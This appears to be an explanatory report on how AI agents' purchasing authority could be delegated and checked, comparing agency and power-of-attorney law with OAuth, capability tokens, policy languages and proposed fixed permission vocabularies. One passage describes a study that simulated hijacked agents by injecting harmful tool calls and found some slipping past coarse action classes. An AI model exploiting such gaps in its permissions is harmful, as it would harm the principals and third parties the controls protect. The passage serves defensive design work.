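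Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things through a retail website, without specifying the website, the product or the kind of customer. Principals may leave such gaps on purpose, because they can't foresee every situation or because the agent knows the business better. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar discretion, and suggests training them to be unsure of what their principals want so that they ask more often.

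No list of forms could replace instructions like these. But the owner could give her agent three pages of plain English about what the bakery likes, and separately sign a standard form that limits the agent's authority with suppliers. Kolt's point counts against a closed list of forms only if that limit has to be unusual, as it is when the owner wants to allow only packaging.

The supplier never hears the owner's instructions, so the law protects it through apparent authority. The supplier must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must come from something the owner said or did, not from the agent's own claim. Giving the agent the title of purchasing manager can be enough.

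The third party also has what lawyers call a duty to inquire. If it knows something that would make a reasonable person doubt the agent's authority, it must ask, and if it doesn't, it can't rely on appearances.

The table shows how these rules would usually work if the bakery's buyer were a person named Maria.

| What happens | Usual result | Who bears the mistake first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner lets Maria spend $2,000, and she orders boxes for $1,400 | Actual authority, so the bakery pays | There is no mistake |
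| The owner tells the supplier that Maria does the bakery's buying, but privately limits her to $2,000. She orders boxes for $2,600 | Apparent authority, so the bakery pays | The bakery |
| As above, but Maria orders boxes for $18,000 and wants them sent to a private house. The supplier asks no questions | The supplier had reason to doubt her, so the bakery probably owes nothing | The supplier |
| Maria has no connection with the bakery and simply says that she works there | No authority, so the bakery owes nothing | The supplier |

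The loss tends to fall on whoever could have avoided it most easily. In the second case, the owner could have mentioned the limit in one sentence, while the supplier had no reason to suspect one. In the third, the supplier could have phoned to check.

These rules make agency law less of a counterexample than it first appears. If the owner keeps a limit private, it usually has no effect on a supplier that had no reason to suspect it, because the supplier can go by what purchasing managers normally do. Principals can therefore set any limits they like with their agents, while strangers can rely on a fairly small number of familiar roles. Those roles are much vaguer than the forms of property because they come from custom, and judges settle the doubtful cases afterwards.

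### What changes when the agent is software

So far, familiar roles are little help in judging an AI agent's authority. Most suppliers have a rough idea of what a purchasing manager may order, but not of what a bakery's purchasing software may order. One owner may let the software buy anything, while another may only let it compare prices.

An AI agent also can't share the loss, because it has no money. If Maria exceeds her authority, the bakery may be able to recover the money from her, and a supplier that the bakery refuses to pay can often sue her. With an agent, the loss stays with the bakery or the supplier, unless one of them has a claim against the company that made or runs the agent.

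The legal position is also unsettled. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and it is far from clear that software can consent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

Courts may reach sensible results by another route. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a Canadian case in which Air Canada's customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That case was easier than the bakery's because the chatbot was on the airline's own website, so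 it was clear whom it worked for.

Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, rather than apply it directly to software. They would prevent some of those harms through APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software accepts requests from another's. For example, a supplier's API might accept only orders and cancellations. This is a kind of closed list, and it limits what agents can do at that supplier, but the supplier can't tell from it whether the bakery allowed a particular order.

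Credentials can also shift work from the bakery to the supplier. Under the ordinary rules, the principal bears most of the risk that its agent will exceed a private limit. But once the agent presents a credential with the words "packaging only", the supplier has notice of the limit and can hardly claim ignorance if it sells the agent an espresso machine. The more unusual terms the bakery puts in the credential, the more the supplier has to interpret at its own risk. Courts would still have to decide whether a supplier has notice of a term that its software received but couldn't understand.

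Apparent authority lets strangers disregard limits they couldn't have known about, but a signed, detailed permission takes away some of that protection. A short list of standard forms would at least mean that suppliers understood the limits they had received. This is a better reason for standard forms than a simple comparison with property.

### When strangers refuse to accept an agent's papers

Human agents have sometimes had the same trouble with written authority. In a power of attorney, one person authorizes another to act for her, for instance to run her bank account if she becomes too ill to do it. She can word the document however she likes, but it won't help her if the bank doesn't accept it.

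A bank has reason to be cautious, because it may have to reimburse the customer if it pays out on a forged or cancelled document, while refusing a valid one mostly inconveniences somebody else. Banks have often asked families to use the bank's own form instead, which doesn't help when the customer is no longer capable of signing.

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) tries to deal with these refusals. It is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), which drafts laws that American states can choose to adopt. The Act's official comments cite a 2002 survey of lawyers in 44 jurisdictions. Of the 371 lawyers who replied, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting powers of attorney accepted, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty.

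The survey shows that refusals were common, but not that unusual wording caused them. The figures don't separate custom documents from standard ones, and a bank that fears forgery may refuse either. The survey also gives no refusal rate, because it counted lawyers who had met the problem, not documents. Lawyers who had struggled with a bank may have been more willing to reply.

The Act includes an optional standard form on which the principal initials any of 13 subjects, such as real property, taxes, insurance, and the operation of a business. Each label stands for a detailed definition elsewhere in the Act, which applies as if she had copied it into the document. A bank clerk who has learned what "retirement plans" covers on one form knows what it covers on every form, unless the principal has changed it.

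Some powers are so easy to abuse that the document must grant them expressly. Even if the principal initials the line for all 13 subjects, an agent can't make gifts, change who will receive a life insurance payment, or pass the authority on to someone else without that express permission. For gifts, the Act also sets a default limit for each recipient, tied to the annual exclusion from federal gift tax. Designers of AI agent permissions could use the same rule for passing on authority, so that the bakery's agent could hire a label agent only if the owner had ticked a box allowing it.

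However, the form's vocabulary isn't closed, because the principal can alter almost anything in the standard part by writing special instructions on the eight blank lines below the boxes. The standard part has nowhere to enter a spending limit. If the bakery used this form for a human buyer, the owner would initial "Operation of Entity or Business" and then write every term that matters to the box supplier on the blank lines: the $2,000 limit, the $5,000 limit, the end date and the word "packaging".

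Besides providing a form, the Act changes who bears the risk. Someone who accepts in good faith a power of attorney that appears to have been notarized can rely on it as valid unless they actually knew of a problem. This holds even if the signature is forged, the principal has cancelled the document, or the agent is exceeding the authority it grants. They have no duty to investigate, but may ask the agent to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a lawyer's opinion on a legal question.

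This goes further than apparent authority, which doesn't excuse a third party that ignored warning signs. NCCUSL put the risk on the principal so that more people would accept these documents. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a supplier that shipped boxes in good faith would be paid even if the bakery had cancelled the permission an hour earlier. A supplier that sincerely believed a label printer counted as packaging would probably be paid too. Suppliers would spend less on checking, and owners would have to be more careful about what they signed.

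The Act gives a person who receives a notarized power of attorney seven business days to accept it or ask for one of the additional documents. If they ask for one, they have five more business days after receiving it to accept the power of attorney. They may not ask for a different form. If they refuse without a good reason, a court may order them to accept the document and pay the other side's legal fees.

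NCCUSL offered states two versions of the penalty for refusing a power of attorney. One covers every notarized power of attorney, whatever its wording. The other covers little besides the standard form, so a principal may still write her own document but can't force anyone to accept it. The second version is closest to the compromise that seems suitable for AI agents, which would let parties use any wording they agree on and otherwise require the standard wording.

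At least two states chose the broader version. The Utah Code section *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* (2025) and the section with the same title in the Colorado Revised Statutes both apply to any notarized power of attorney. The legislatures evidently thought people could cope with custom documents if the law protected those who accepted them and punished those who didn't. That favours Hansmann and Kraakman's view that reliable proof matters more than a short list. But a supplier's software has perhaps a second or two to read a custom document, whereas a bank officer has seven business days and a legal department.

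There is some evidence that the standard form helps. NCCUSL reports that lawyers and members of the public use such forms widely in Illinois and New York, where they have existed for many years, and that familiarity makes acceptance easier, but it gives no refusal rates from before and after the forms were introduced. In the twenty years before the Act, the number of jurisdictions with a statutory form grew from a few to 18. Legislators evidently found the idea attractive, though several may have just copied their neighbours.

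Forms also need updating. Nearly every state had once followed an earlier uniform act on powers of attorney, but by the time of NCCUSL's review most had added their own provisions on matters the act didn't cover. CalMatters' *AB 2199* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in California in February 2026 would rewrite the state's existing statutory form. After each change, banks have to learn the new version while people continue to bring in the old one.

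The Act's penalties would do little for the bakery even if they covered software, because they don't apply to anyone who would have been free to turn away the principal herself. A bank that holds a woman's savings has to deal with her, and therefore with her agent. But a box supplier that has never heard of the bakery can usually refuse to deal with it or its agent. The law intervened where the principal had no alternative, whereas the bakery can try another supplier.

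That freedom to refuse is the main reason agents' permissions need less standardization than rights in land, but a change in the law could reduce this freedom. Zhang and Xu argue that if platforms can shut agents out at will, customers and agent makers will invest too little in them for fear of later losing access. If customers had an unconditional right to use agents, the makers would spend too little on safety, because some of the harm would fall on others. In their simulations, which use illustrative figures, the best results come from an intermediate rule, under which a platform may not turn away an agent merely for being software if the agent meets a verifiable standard that includes clear authorization and a way to revoke it.

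Such a rule would apply first to platforms where the customer already has an account. If it were later extended to suppliers who are strangers, they could no longer protect themselves by refusing whatever they didn't understand. Lawmakers would then, in effect, have to list the permissions a supplier must be able to read.

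## How do open-ended delegation schemes work, and what does checking one involve?

Most technical schemes for delegating authority specify the format for sending a permission and how to prove where it came from, but they leave the wording to whoever issues or accepts it. They have no list of permissions that a supplier must be able to read.

Software can confirm a signature, a date or a sum in a few milliseconds, but someone has to interpret a word like "packaging", either when the order arrives or beforehand, by writing the interpretation into software. The schemes differ a good deal in who interprets such words.

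### OAuth scopes

OAuth is the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, set out the version now in general use, and the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) publishes it. It lets a program use someone's account without having the password. If the bakery already has an account with the box supplier, the process goes like this:

1. The agent sends the bakery's owner to the supplier's authorization server, the part of its system that issues tokens, and asks for the scope `orders.create`.
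2. The owner logs in and sees a question such as "Allow Bakery Buyer to place orders?"
3. If she agrees, the server issues an access token to the agent.
4. The agent sends the token with each order. The supplier confirms that its own server issued the token, that it hasn't expired, and that it covers `orders.create`.

The supplier knows what the scope means because it defined the scope. Another supplier might use `orders.create` for draft orders that a person must confirm, or call the same permission `purchase`. The agent's developer has to learn what each supplier's scopes mean.

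The scope also includes none of the bakery's limits. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this kind of loss with a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the system reduces that to a general permission to send mail, the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, the supplier would accept a $9,000 order for an espresso machine under `orders.create`.

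OAuth is a poor fit for strangers because the bakery needs an account first and the agent's software usually has to register with each server. Hardt, who has since designed a separate protocol for agents, points out in *AAuth Protocol* (2026) that GitHub doesn't recognize the identifier Google issues to a program. That was tolerable when developers knew in advance which services their software would call, but a purchasing agent may not find the box supplier until it starts looking for boxes.

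### Structured details

A scope is only a name, so it has no good place for an amount or a payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard known as RAR, added a structured object for such details. One of their examples is a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. The bakery's permission might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "https://boxes.example/purchase",
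  "actions": ["create"],
  "category": "packaging",
  "max_per_order": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "2000.00" },
  "valid_until": "2027-03-31"
}
```

Only `type` and `actions` come from the standard. The value of `type` determines which other fields may appear and what they mean, and the authorization server controls that meaning. Any service can make up a type. If a type is meant for many servers, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend naming it with a web address that its designer controls, so that two designers don't pick the same name. The address is only a label; under the standard, it need not lead to a definition, and software need not look for one there.

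The server must refuse a request if the type is unknown, if a known type contains an unknown field, or if a required field is missing or has an invalid value. If the bakery adds `"no_plastic": true` and the supplier's type has no such field, the supplier's server rejects the whole request, which is better than ignoring the condition and shipping plastic boxes.

Simple fields can also grant more than they seem to. If a request lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos", it covers all four combinations. A program that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

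There is no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. The authorization server therefore needs its own comparison rules for each type. "Labels" and "packaging" raise the same difficulty, even in a structured format.

Hardt says agreeing on types and structures is workable within one service but "combinatorially explosive across arbitrary services", though he gives no figures and is promoting a rival design. Zehavi (2026), of Raiffeisen Bank International, makes a milder version of this complaint in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. RAR defines no way to describe a type, so developers depend on arrangements made outside it. Zehavi proposes letting programs discover the descriptions automatically. RAR does allow an entire industry to adopt one shared type, so it could carry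 a standard form as easily as a custom one.

A related OAuth standard, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom. If the label agent places the order, its token can name the bakery as the subject and the label agent as the current actor, and also list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor. The supplier is supposed to decide based on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as background information.

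*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) finds that token exchange doesn't let an arbitrary third party verify that authority narrowed at every step or that the principal stayed the same. The server that issued the new token may have checked both, but the supplier has to trust that it did.

### Capability tokens

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, proposes replacing the question "Who are you?" with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" A capability token is a credential sent with a request to prove that the request is authorized. The holder can usually add constraints, often called caveats, before passing the token on.

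Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash. This is a function, written *H* here, that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly run it backwards. Suppose the supplier has a secret key *k* and issues a macaroon for the bakery's account:

- *s₀ = H(k, "place orders for account 4471")*
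- *s₁ = H(s₀, "total at most $2,000")*
- *s₂ = H(s₁, "not after 31 March")*

The purchasing agent receives the three pieces of text and *s₂*, but not *k*, *s₀* or *s₁*. To hire the label agent, it adds a caveat by computing *s₃ = H(s₂, "total at most $300")*, then hands over the four pieces of text and *s₃*. The label agent can't remove the $300 limit, because that would require *s₂*, which it can't work out from *s₃*. When an order arrives, the supplier starts from *k*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the string it received. It then tests the order against every caveat and refuses the order if it doesn't understand one.

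Verifying a macaroon requires the same secret as creating one, so whoever can check it can also forge it. This is harmless when the supplier issues macaroons for its own accounts. If the bakery issued one, a supplier that had never dealt with the bakery would have to ask the bakery's server to verify it.

Macaroons can handle the weekly limit with a caveat that requires confirmation from another service, such as one that keeps the bakery's running total. The agent gets a second macaroon from that service for the $1,400 order and presents both to the supplier. The supplier can verify the confirmation without knowing when the bakery's week starts or how it counts refunds.

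Biscuit, another token format, uses digital signatures, so a supplier needs only the issuer's public key. Each block of the token contains the public key for the next block, and the holder receives the matching private key. The holder can therefore sign an additional block but can't alter the earlier ones. Biscuit states its caveats in a small logic language:

```
check if order_total($t), $t <= 2000
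```

The supplier's software supplies facts about the order, such as `order_total(1400)`, and the check looks for a fact that meets its condition. If the software calls this figure `invoice_amount` instead, the check finds no match and rejects an order well within the limit, which is annoying but safe.

Suppose both sides use `order_total`, but the bakery includes tax in it and the supplier doesn't. An order for $1,950 plus $156 in tax passes the check, and the bakery owes $2,106. The signatures are all valid, but they prove only that the bakery wrote `order_total`, not that the supplier uses the term in the same sense. Telling the supplier to refuse terms it doesn't know wouldn't prevent this error, because the supplier thinks it knows what `order_total` means.

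UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) is a signature-based scheme from developers of applications that work without a central server. A party's identifier usually contains its public key, so nobody has to look the key up. Each delegation names the giver, the receiver, the party whose authority is at stake, a command such as `/order/create`, and any conditions. If the label agent orders $280 of labels, the supplier receives two delegations and a signed request, and must confirm that:

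- the bakery signed the delegation to the purchasing agent;
- the purchasing agent signed the delegation to the label agent;
- the label agent signed the order;
- both delegations are still in force;
- the order meets the conditions in both.

Software can do the first three with certainty. It can compare dates too, but it may have to go online to find out whether anyone has revoked a delegation. Whether it can do the last depends on how the conditions are worded.

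Because the order must meet both sets of conditions, the supplier doesn't have to decide whether "labels" is narrower than "packaging". If the purchasing agent writes something broader than its own permission, the label agent gains no extra authority. Macaroons and Biscuit have the same property. The supplier must still decide whether a particular roll of stickers counts as labels and whether it counts as packaging.

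zCAP-LD (Authorization Capabilities for Linked Data) builds similar signed chains in a format where each term can stand for a full web address. This keeps the bakery's "packaging" separate from a florist's "packaging". The supplier's software can tell that these are two terms, but not whether they cover the same goods.

A shared limit can be exceeded even when every link in a delegation chain meets its conditions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and authorizes two helpers to buy one each. Neither helper exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, if the purchasing agent passes its $5,000 weekly limit to both a label agent and a ribbon agent, both chains will verify even if the two agents spend a combined $10,000 in a week.

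Bucci and colleagues also criticize the safeguard of forbidding agents to delegate their authority. An agent under such a ban can still share its secret key or forward another agent's requests as its own, and the records then no longer show who did what. This is a fair objection to relying on a ban for security. But a box on the form that allows or forbids delegation, as in the power of attorney form, would still help settle who bears the loss afterwards.

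### Policy languages

Cedar, which Amazon created, and Rego, the language of a tool called Open Policy Agent (OPA), express permissions as short programs. The bakery's rule in Cedar might be:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"bakery-buyer",
        action == Action::"placeOrder", resource)
when { context.category == "packaging" && context.total <= 2000 };
```

A policy like this has no signature, so it isn't a credential, and a token or some other channel has to deliver it and show who wrote it. Cedar always returns the same decision for the same rule and facts. But the supplier's own system provides `context.category`, and if its catalogue lists a label printer as "packaging", Cedar will allow the bakery's agent to buy it.

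Missing information can lead a system to approve a request it should deny. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, so an order with no category fails under the rule above. But Cedar also skips any rule it can't evaluate, including rules that forbid something. Suppose the bakery permits all purchases except those where `context.hazardous` is true. If the supplier's data has no `hazardous` field, Cedar skips the prohibition and approves an order for a drum of solvent. Rego poses a similar risk because a rule that depends on a missing value normally doesn't apply.

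Developers can catch such mistakes by checking Cedar rules against a schema, which lists the fields the data will contain. Analysis tools can also prove that one Cedar policy never allows more than another. Both techniques depend on the bakery and the supplier having already agreed on the fields, which strangers haven't done.

### The internet drafts for agents

Engineers have used internet drafts to propose several schemes specifically for agents. These drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless someone updates them. Individuals can submit them, so a draft doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed the idea.

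*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) has the agent write a rule in the policy language Rego and send it to the shop's authorization server. The second revision, from March 2026, had an expiry date of 17 September. In its example, a user says, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The server shows her a readable version of the proposed rule. If she approves, it stores the rule and issues a token that contains only the rule's identifier, `opa-policy-789`. The shop can look up the rule, but a third party without access to the server can't tell the limit from the identifier.

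The user in the example approves adding "items under $50" to her cart until 23:59. The rule is:

```
allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }
```

The rule blocks two $30 items in one transaction, though the sentence allows them, and it permits a single $50 item, which the sentence does not. It names no currency and doesn't restrict the agent to filling a cart. The token expires at 23:59 in Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7:59 the next morning in Beijing. Recent versions of OPA would also reject the rule by default, because they require the word `if` after `allow`. Specialists wrote this one-line rule to match one short sentence and still left these gaps, although an illustration in a draft needn't be as careful as a product.

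The token includes a signed record of the exact text the user saw and her click confirming it. The draft also calls for a record of how the system turned "cheap" into $50. These records won't prevent a misunderstanding, but they would help show where it began.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) deals mainly with a different risk, that the company running the agent will change the agent's instructions after the user has approved them. Nelson works for Authproof, which offers the protocol as a hosted service. The May 2026 version had an expiry date of 22 November. The bakery's owner signs a receipt listing allowed and denied actions, a time window and a fingerprint of the company's instructions. The agent may not start work until a public log has recorded the receipt. If the company later changes the instructions, they no longer match the fingerprint.

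The receipt describes each action with two strings, an operation and a resource, and prohibits any action not listed. Nelson bans natural language from these fields, but `goods/packaging` is no clearer than the English word "packaging". The basic entry also has no separate field for an amount. The draft requires verifiers to ignore metadata they don't recognize, so if the bakery put its $2,000 limit in the optional metadata, a supplier that didn't recognize the entry would process the order without the limit.

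Reece's draft lists requirements but proposes no mechanism. The current version dates from August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027. Reece wants a third party to be able to verify a whole delegation chain using what it receives and what it has already stored, without contacting the principal's organization for each request. This would save time and stop that organization from learning about every use. But the third party might then act on an out-of-date list of revoked permissions, so Reece requires a limit on how old the list can be.

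Reece adds that no mechanism can remove the need to trust, at first, that a stranger's key belongs to a real business, although later orders can build on that trust.

Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, warns that two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. Rosenberg and White (2025) wrote one of them, *AAuth*, for customer-service agents that talk to people by phone or text message. The agent collects personal details, such as a date of birth and the last digits of a social security number, and the authorization server issues a token only if they all match one customer. If the agent invents one of the details, the combination will probably match nobody. The scopes still come from the service that accepts the token. Rosenberg and White's draft expired in April 2026.

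Hardt's AAuth is still active. Its eleventh revision is dated 25 September 2026, and Flanagan reports that it now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. It gives each principal a "person server", which handles consent and keeps a record of what the agent does. The protocol offers five kinds of access, depending on what the supplier needs to know. One of them would suit a supplier that has never met the bakery:

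1. The agent presents a token in which the bakery's person server identifies the bakery.
2. The supplier returns a signed description of the access that the order requires.
3. The agent takes this description to the person server, which compares it with the agent's "mission", a plain-language account of the job that the owner has approved. The server may ask the agent for reasons or ask the owner to decide.
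4. If the answer is yes, the person server issues a token for the agent to present to the supplier.

The supplier states what it needs in its own terms, and the bakery's server decides whether cake boxes fit the mission, so the supplier never has to know what the bakery means by "packaging". Of all these designs, this one saves strangers the most work in figuring out what a permission covers.

However, the person server has to be available and understand the scopes that each supplier defines. The approval is also only as specific as the supplier's request. If the request names only `orders.create`, the agent could place any order until the token expires, which may be up to an hour later. The supplier also still needs some reason to believe that the person server represents a real bakery.

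Hardt and Reece disagree about whether a supplier should see the delegation chain. Hardt dropped the chain from the tokens because a supplier has no relationship with agents further back and can't evaluate them. The person server keeps a record of the chain instead. Reece would let the supplier check every link itself. Hardt's version is simpler for the supplier and more private for the bakery, but the supplier must put much more trust in one server.

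### What free wording is good for

Lodderstedt and colleagues give examples of permission to use photographs taken at particular coordinates and to read medical records in certain sensitive categories. A general list of permissions would be unlikely to cover either. A service that writes its own types can offer such permissions as soon as its customers want them, without waiting for a committee.

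Free wording also helps with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Bucci and colleagues note that an agent checking a bank balance shouldn't be able to spend the money. With a capability token, the purchasing agent can, without contacting the bakery, limit a helper to one $280 order in the next ten minutes. A fixed form could set the same limits if it had blanks for the amount and the time, but it might have no blank for "only recycled paper".

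Hardt goes further, arguing that no shared vocabulary can capture appropriate access because it is "contextual, evolving, and domain-specific". His example is whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. That judgment belongs in the principal's private instructions to the agent. The box supplier only needs to know whether $1,400 is below $2,000, and Hardt himself assigns questions with mechanical answers to fixed rules.

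Hardt's own protocol also reuses a short shared list where one exists. An agent that needs to provide information about its principal uses scopes such as `profile`, `email`, `address` and `phone` from the OpenID Connect login standard. Hardt reuses them because familiar terms make adoption easier, and the same reasoning seems to apply to spending limits.

The table compares the schemes that specify a mechanism. "Offline" means without contacting the issuer when the order arrives. The last column covers only terms that the supplier's software doesn't recognize, because none of these schemes can detect when both sides recognize a term but understand it differently.

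| Scheme | Who defines the terms? | Can a stranger verify it offline? | Can the holder narrow it alone? | What happens with an unknown term? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth scopes | The accepting service | No, the service relies on its own authorization server | No, it must ask the server | The server refuses it or leaves it out |
| RAR | The service, or whoever publishes a shared type | No, as with scopes | No, it must ask the server | The server refuses the request |
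| Token exchange | The server that issues the new token | Only if it already trusts that server | No, it must ask the server | Depends on the server |
| Macaroons | The service with the secret key | No | Yes | The service refuses the request |
| Biscuit | The issuer, using facts that the accepting service supplies | Yes, with the issuer's public key | Yes | A check that needs a missing fact fails |
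| UCAN | Whoever designs the command | Yes, apart from recent revocations | Yes | The verifier should refuse |
| zCAP-LD | Whoever publishes the term | Yes, once it has the necessary keys | Yes | The verifier should refuse |
| Cedar and Rego | The policy's author and whoever supplies the data | Not from the policy alone, which is unsigned | Not without a token or server to carry the change | Depends on the rule, and a prohibition may lapse |
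| Agent Operation Authorization | The agent, with the user's approval | No, the token contains only a policy identifier | No, the server must record each delegation | Depends on the Rego rule |
| Delegation Receipts | The user who signs the receipt | Yes, for the signature and the proof of logging | Yes, by issuing a sub-receipt | Unlisted actions fail, but verifiers ignore unknown metadata |
| Hardt's AAuth | The accepting service | Yes, with the person server's stored key, but the agent must first obtain the token online | No, it must ask the person server | Requests may include only scopes that the service has published |

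## What would a small, fixed vocabulary of permissions look like?

A standard could prevent some misunderstandings between strangers by fixing terms in advance. For example, the sentence "The purchasing agent may order packaging for up to $2,000 until 31 March, and may pass this permission on once" contains an action (ordering), constraints on it (the goods, the price and the date) and a rule about delegation. A standard could fix the actions, the kinds of constraint or the kinds of delegation, and leave the rest open.

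Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that delegation has the cryptography it needs but lacks a shared vocabulary. They cite a test on 5,400 computer-generated delegation chains in which software verified each link in about 0.22 milliseconds.

### Lists of actions

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a very short list of actions, including reading, writing, sharing, listing who has access, and creating another agent. Users may add to it. Companies can use the list to search the logs of many different tools. But it is too coarse for permissions, because ordering cake boxes and changing the delivery address would presumably both count as writing.

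Coarse permission categories can allow a harmful action because it falls in the same category as the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a system that sorts an agent's tools into classes of action and allows or forbids whole classes. Muruaga imitated an agent under an attacker's control by inserting a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, but in 14 of those the harmful action belonged to the same class as the user's task. Twelve of those 14 created a calendar event, which counted as "write". Finer classes would have separated some of these cases, but Muruaga already needed six to eight classes in each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat) and had to write separate sorting rules for each.

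Longer lists tend to allow additions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives actions two-part names, such as `file:read` and `db:delete`, and lets any organization add its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a vocabulary for financial trading, with separate groups of actions for looking up information, managing a portfolio, executing trades and administration. Firms may add actions but should keep the groups distinct, so that they can stop an agent from trading while still letting it look up prices.

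### Four kinds of constraint

Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, standardizes constraints but leaves the names of actions to others. The proposal defines four types of constraint, each with a rule for testing a request and a rule for narrowing the constraint when one agent passes authority to another.

| Type | A request passes if | The delegate's version must |
| --- | --- | --- |
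| Numeric limit | A named number satisfies a comparison, such as "at most 2,000" | Be equally strict or stricter, so a ceiling may fall but not rise |
| Time window | The time of the request falls between two dates in a stated time zone and, if the constraint lists weekdays, on one of them | Fall entirely within the original window |
| Enumerated list | The value is on the allowed list, if there is one, and not on the denied list | Allow the same items or fewer, and deny the same items or more |
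| String pattern | A piece of text matches exactly, or has the right beginning, the right ending or a simple wildcard match | Match only text that the original pattern also matches |

Two numeric limits on the same field make a range, so an insurer could let its agent settle claims for between $500 and $5,000.

A request must pass every constraint in the credential. The supplier must refuse the request if the credential contains a type of constraint that the supplier's software doesn't recognize, or if the request lacks a field that a constraint refers to. The supplier may apply rules of its own, but these can only tighten the credential's limits. If the credential allows $2,000 and the supplier accepts at most $1,500 from any agent, the limit is $1,500. If the supplier would accept $10,000, the limit is still $2,000.

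Wei and Xiong state the reason for refusing as a theorem: a system that drops a restriction it can't express enforces a wider permission than the principal gave.

Madhira chose simple types over a full policy language so that programs written by different companies would reach the same decision. The design excludes regular expressions, a more powerful notation for text patterns, because they come in several dialects, which could lead to different decisions, and because some expressions take a computer an extremely long time to evaluate.

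*AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity tokens, offers a similar short list in its simplest setting. The four templates are a list of permitted tools, a spending ceiling, a maximum number of onward delegations and an expiry time. The user fills in the values, and the software writes each check in a prescribed wording, so every implementation produces the same check. Anyone who needs more can switch to the full logic language of Biscuit tokens. Both designs can express a price ceiling, an end date and a list of permitted items, probably the conditions most principals would ask for first.

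### The bakery's permission in this format

The bakery's credential might contain:

```
permission: goods.order
1. numeric limit     core.amount         at most 2000, USD
2. enumerated list   core.currency_code  allowed: USD
3. time window       core.request_time   1 Feb to 31 Mar 2027, New York time
4. string pattern    retail.category     begins with "goods/packaging/"
```

The names that begin with `core` come from Madhira's shared vocabulary. The other two, `goods.order` and `retail.category`, are invented for this example because the proposal has no vocabulary for shops.

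On 16 February the agent orders $1,400 worth of cake boxes. The supplier first confirms that the signature is valid, that it trusts whoever signed the credential, that the credential is meant for this supplier, that the right agent is presenting it, and that it has neither expired nor been revoked. Then it tests the order:

1. The credential permits `goods.order`.
2. The amount, 1,400, is at most 2,000.
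3. The currency is US dollars.
4. 16 February falls within the window.
5. The supplier lists the boxes under `goods/packaging/boxes/`, which begins with the required text.
6. The order meets the supplier's own rules.

The supplier accepts the order. The next day, the agent tries to buy a $900 label printer, which the supplier lists under `goods/equipment/printers/`. The order passes the tests for amount, currency and date but fails the test for category. Because an order must pass every test, the supplier refuses it. As with Cedar, the result depends on how the supplier's catalogue classifies the printer.

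The second constraint is needed even though the first already mentions dollars, because Madhira's rule for numeric limits compares only the numbers, not the currencies. Without the second constraint, an order for 1,900 pounds sterling could pass. Dates need similar care. In one of Madhira's examples, the window is in New York time but its start and end carry the suffix for Coordinated Universal Time, so the two readings differ by four hours.

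The rule about missing fields can also block harmless requests. Suppose the owner adds a second permission, `goods.cancel`, to the same credential. A cancellation has no amount, so the first constraint refers to a missing field and the supplier must refuse. The bakery therefore needs a separate credential for cancellations. It would also need two credentials to allow "up to $2,000 for boxes or up to $300 for ribbon", because every constraint in a credential applies to every request and constraints can't be joined with "or".

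### Passing the permission on

Suppose the purchasing agent now delegates the search for printed labels to a label agent.

| Constraint | Purchasing agent | Label agent | Why this is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | At most $2,000 | At most $300 | 300 is less than 2,000 |
| Currency | US dollars | US dollars | A constraint may stay the same |
| Time | 1 February to 31 March | 16 to 20 February | The second period lies inside the first |
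| Category | Begins with `goods/packaging/` | Begins with `goods/packaging/labels/` | Anything that matches the second also matches the first |

A computer can check every row without a definition of "label". This improves on OAuth's structured requests, where each service needs its own rules to decide whether one request is narrower than another. But the check works only because the category names form a hierarchy. If the owner had used an enumerated list containing only "packaging" and the purchasing agent had replaced it with "labels", the software would have rejected the delegation because "labels" wasn't on the original list.

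The purchasing agent can't leave out a constraint either. If the label agent's credential had no time window, its authority would outlast the bakery's permission, so the supplier must reject the whole chain.

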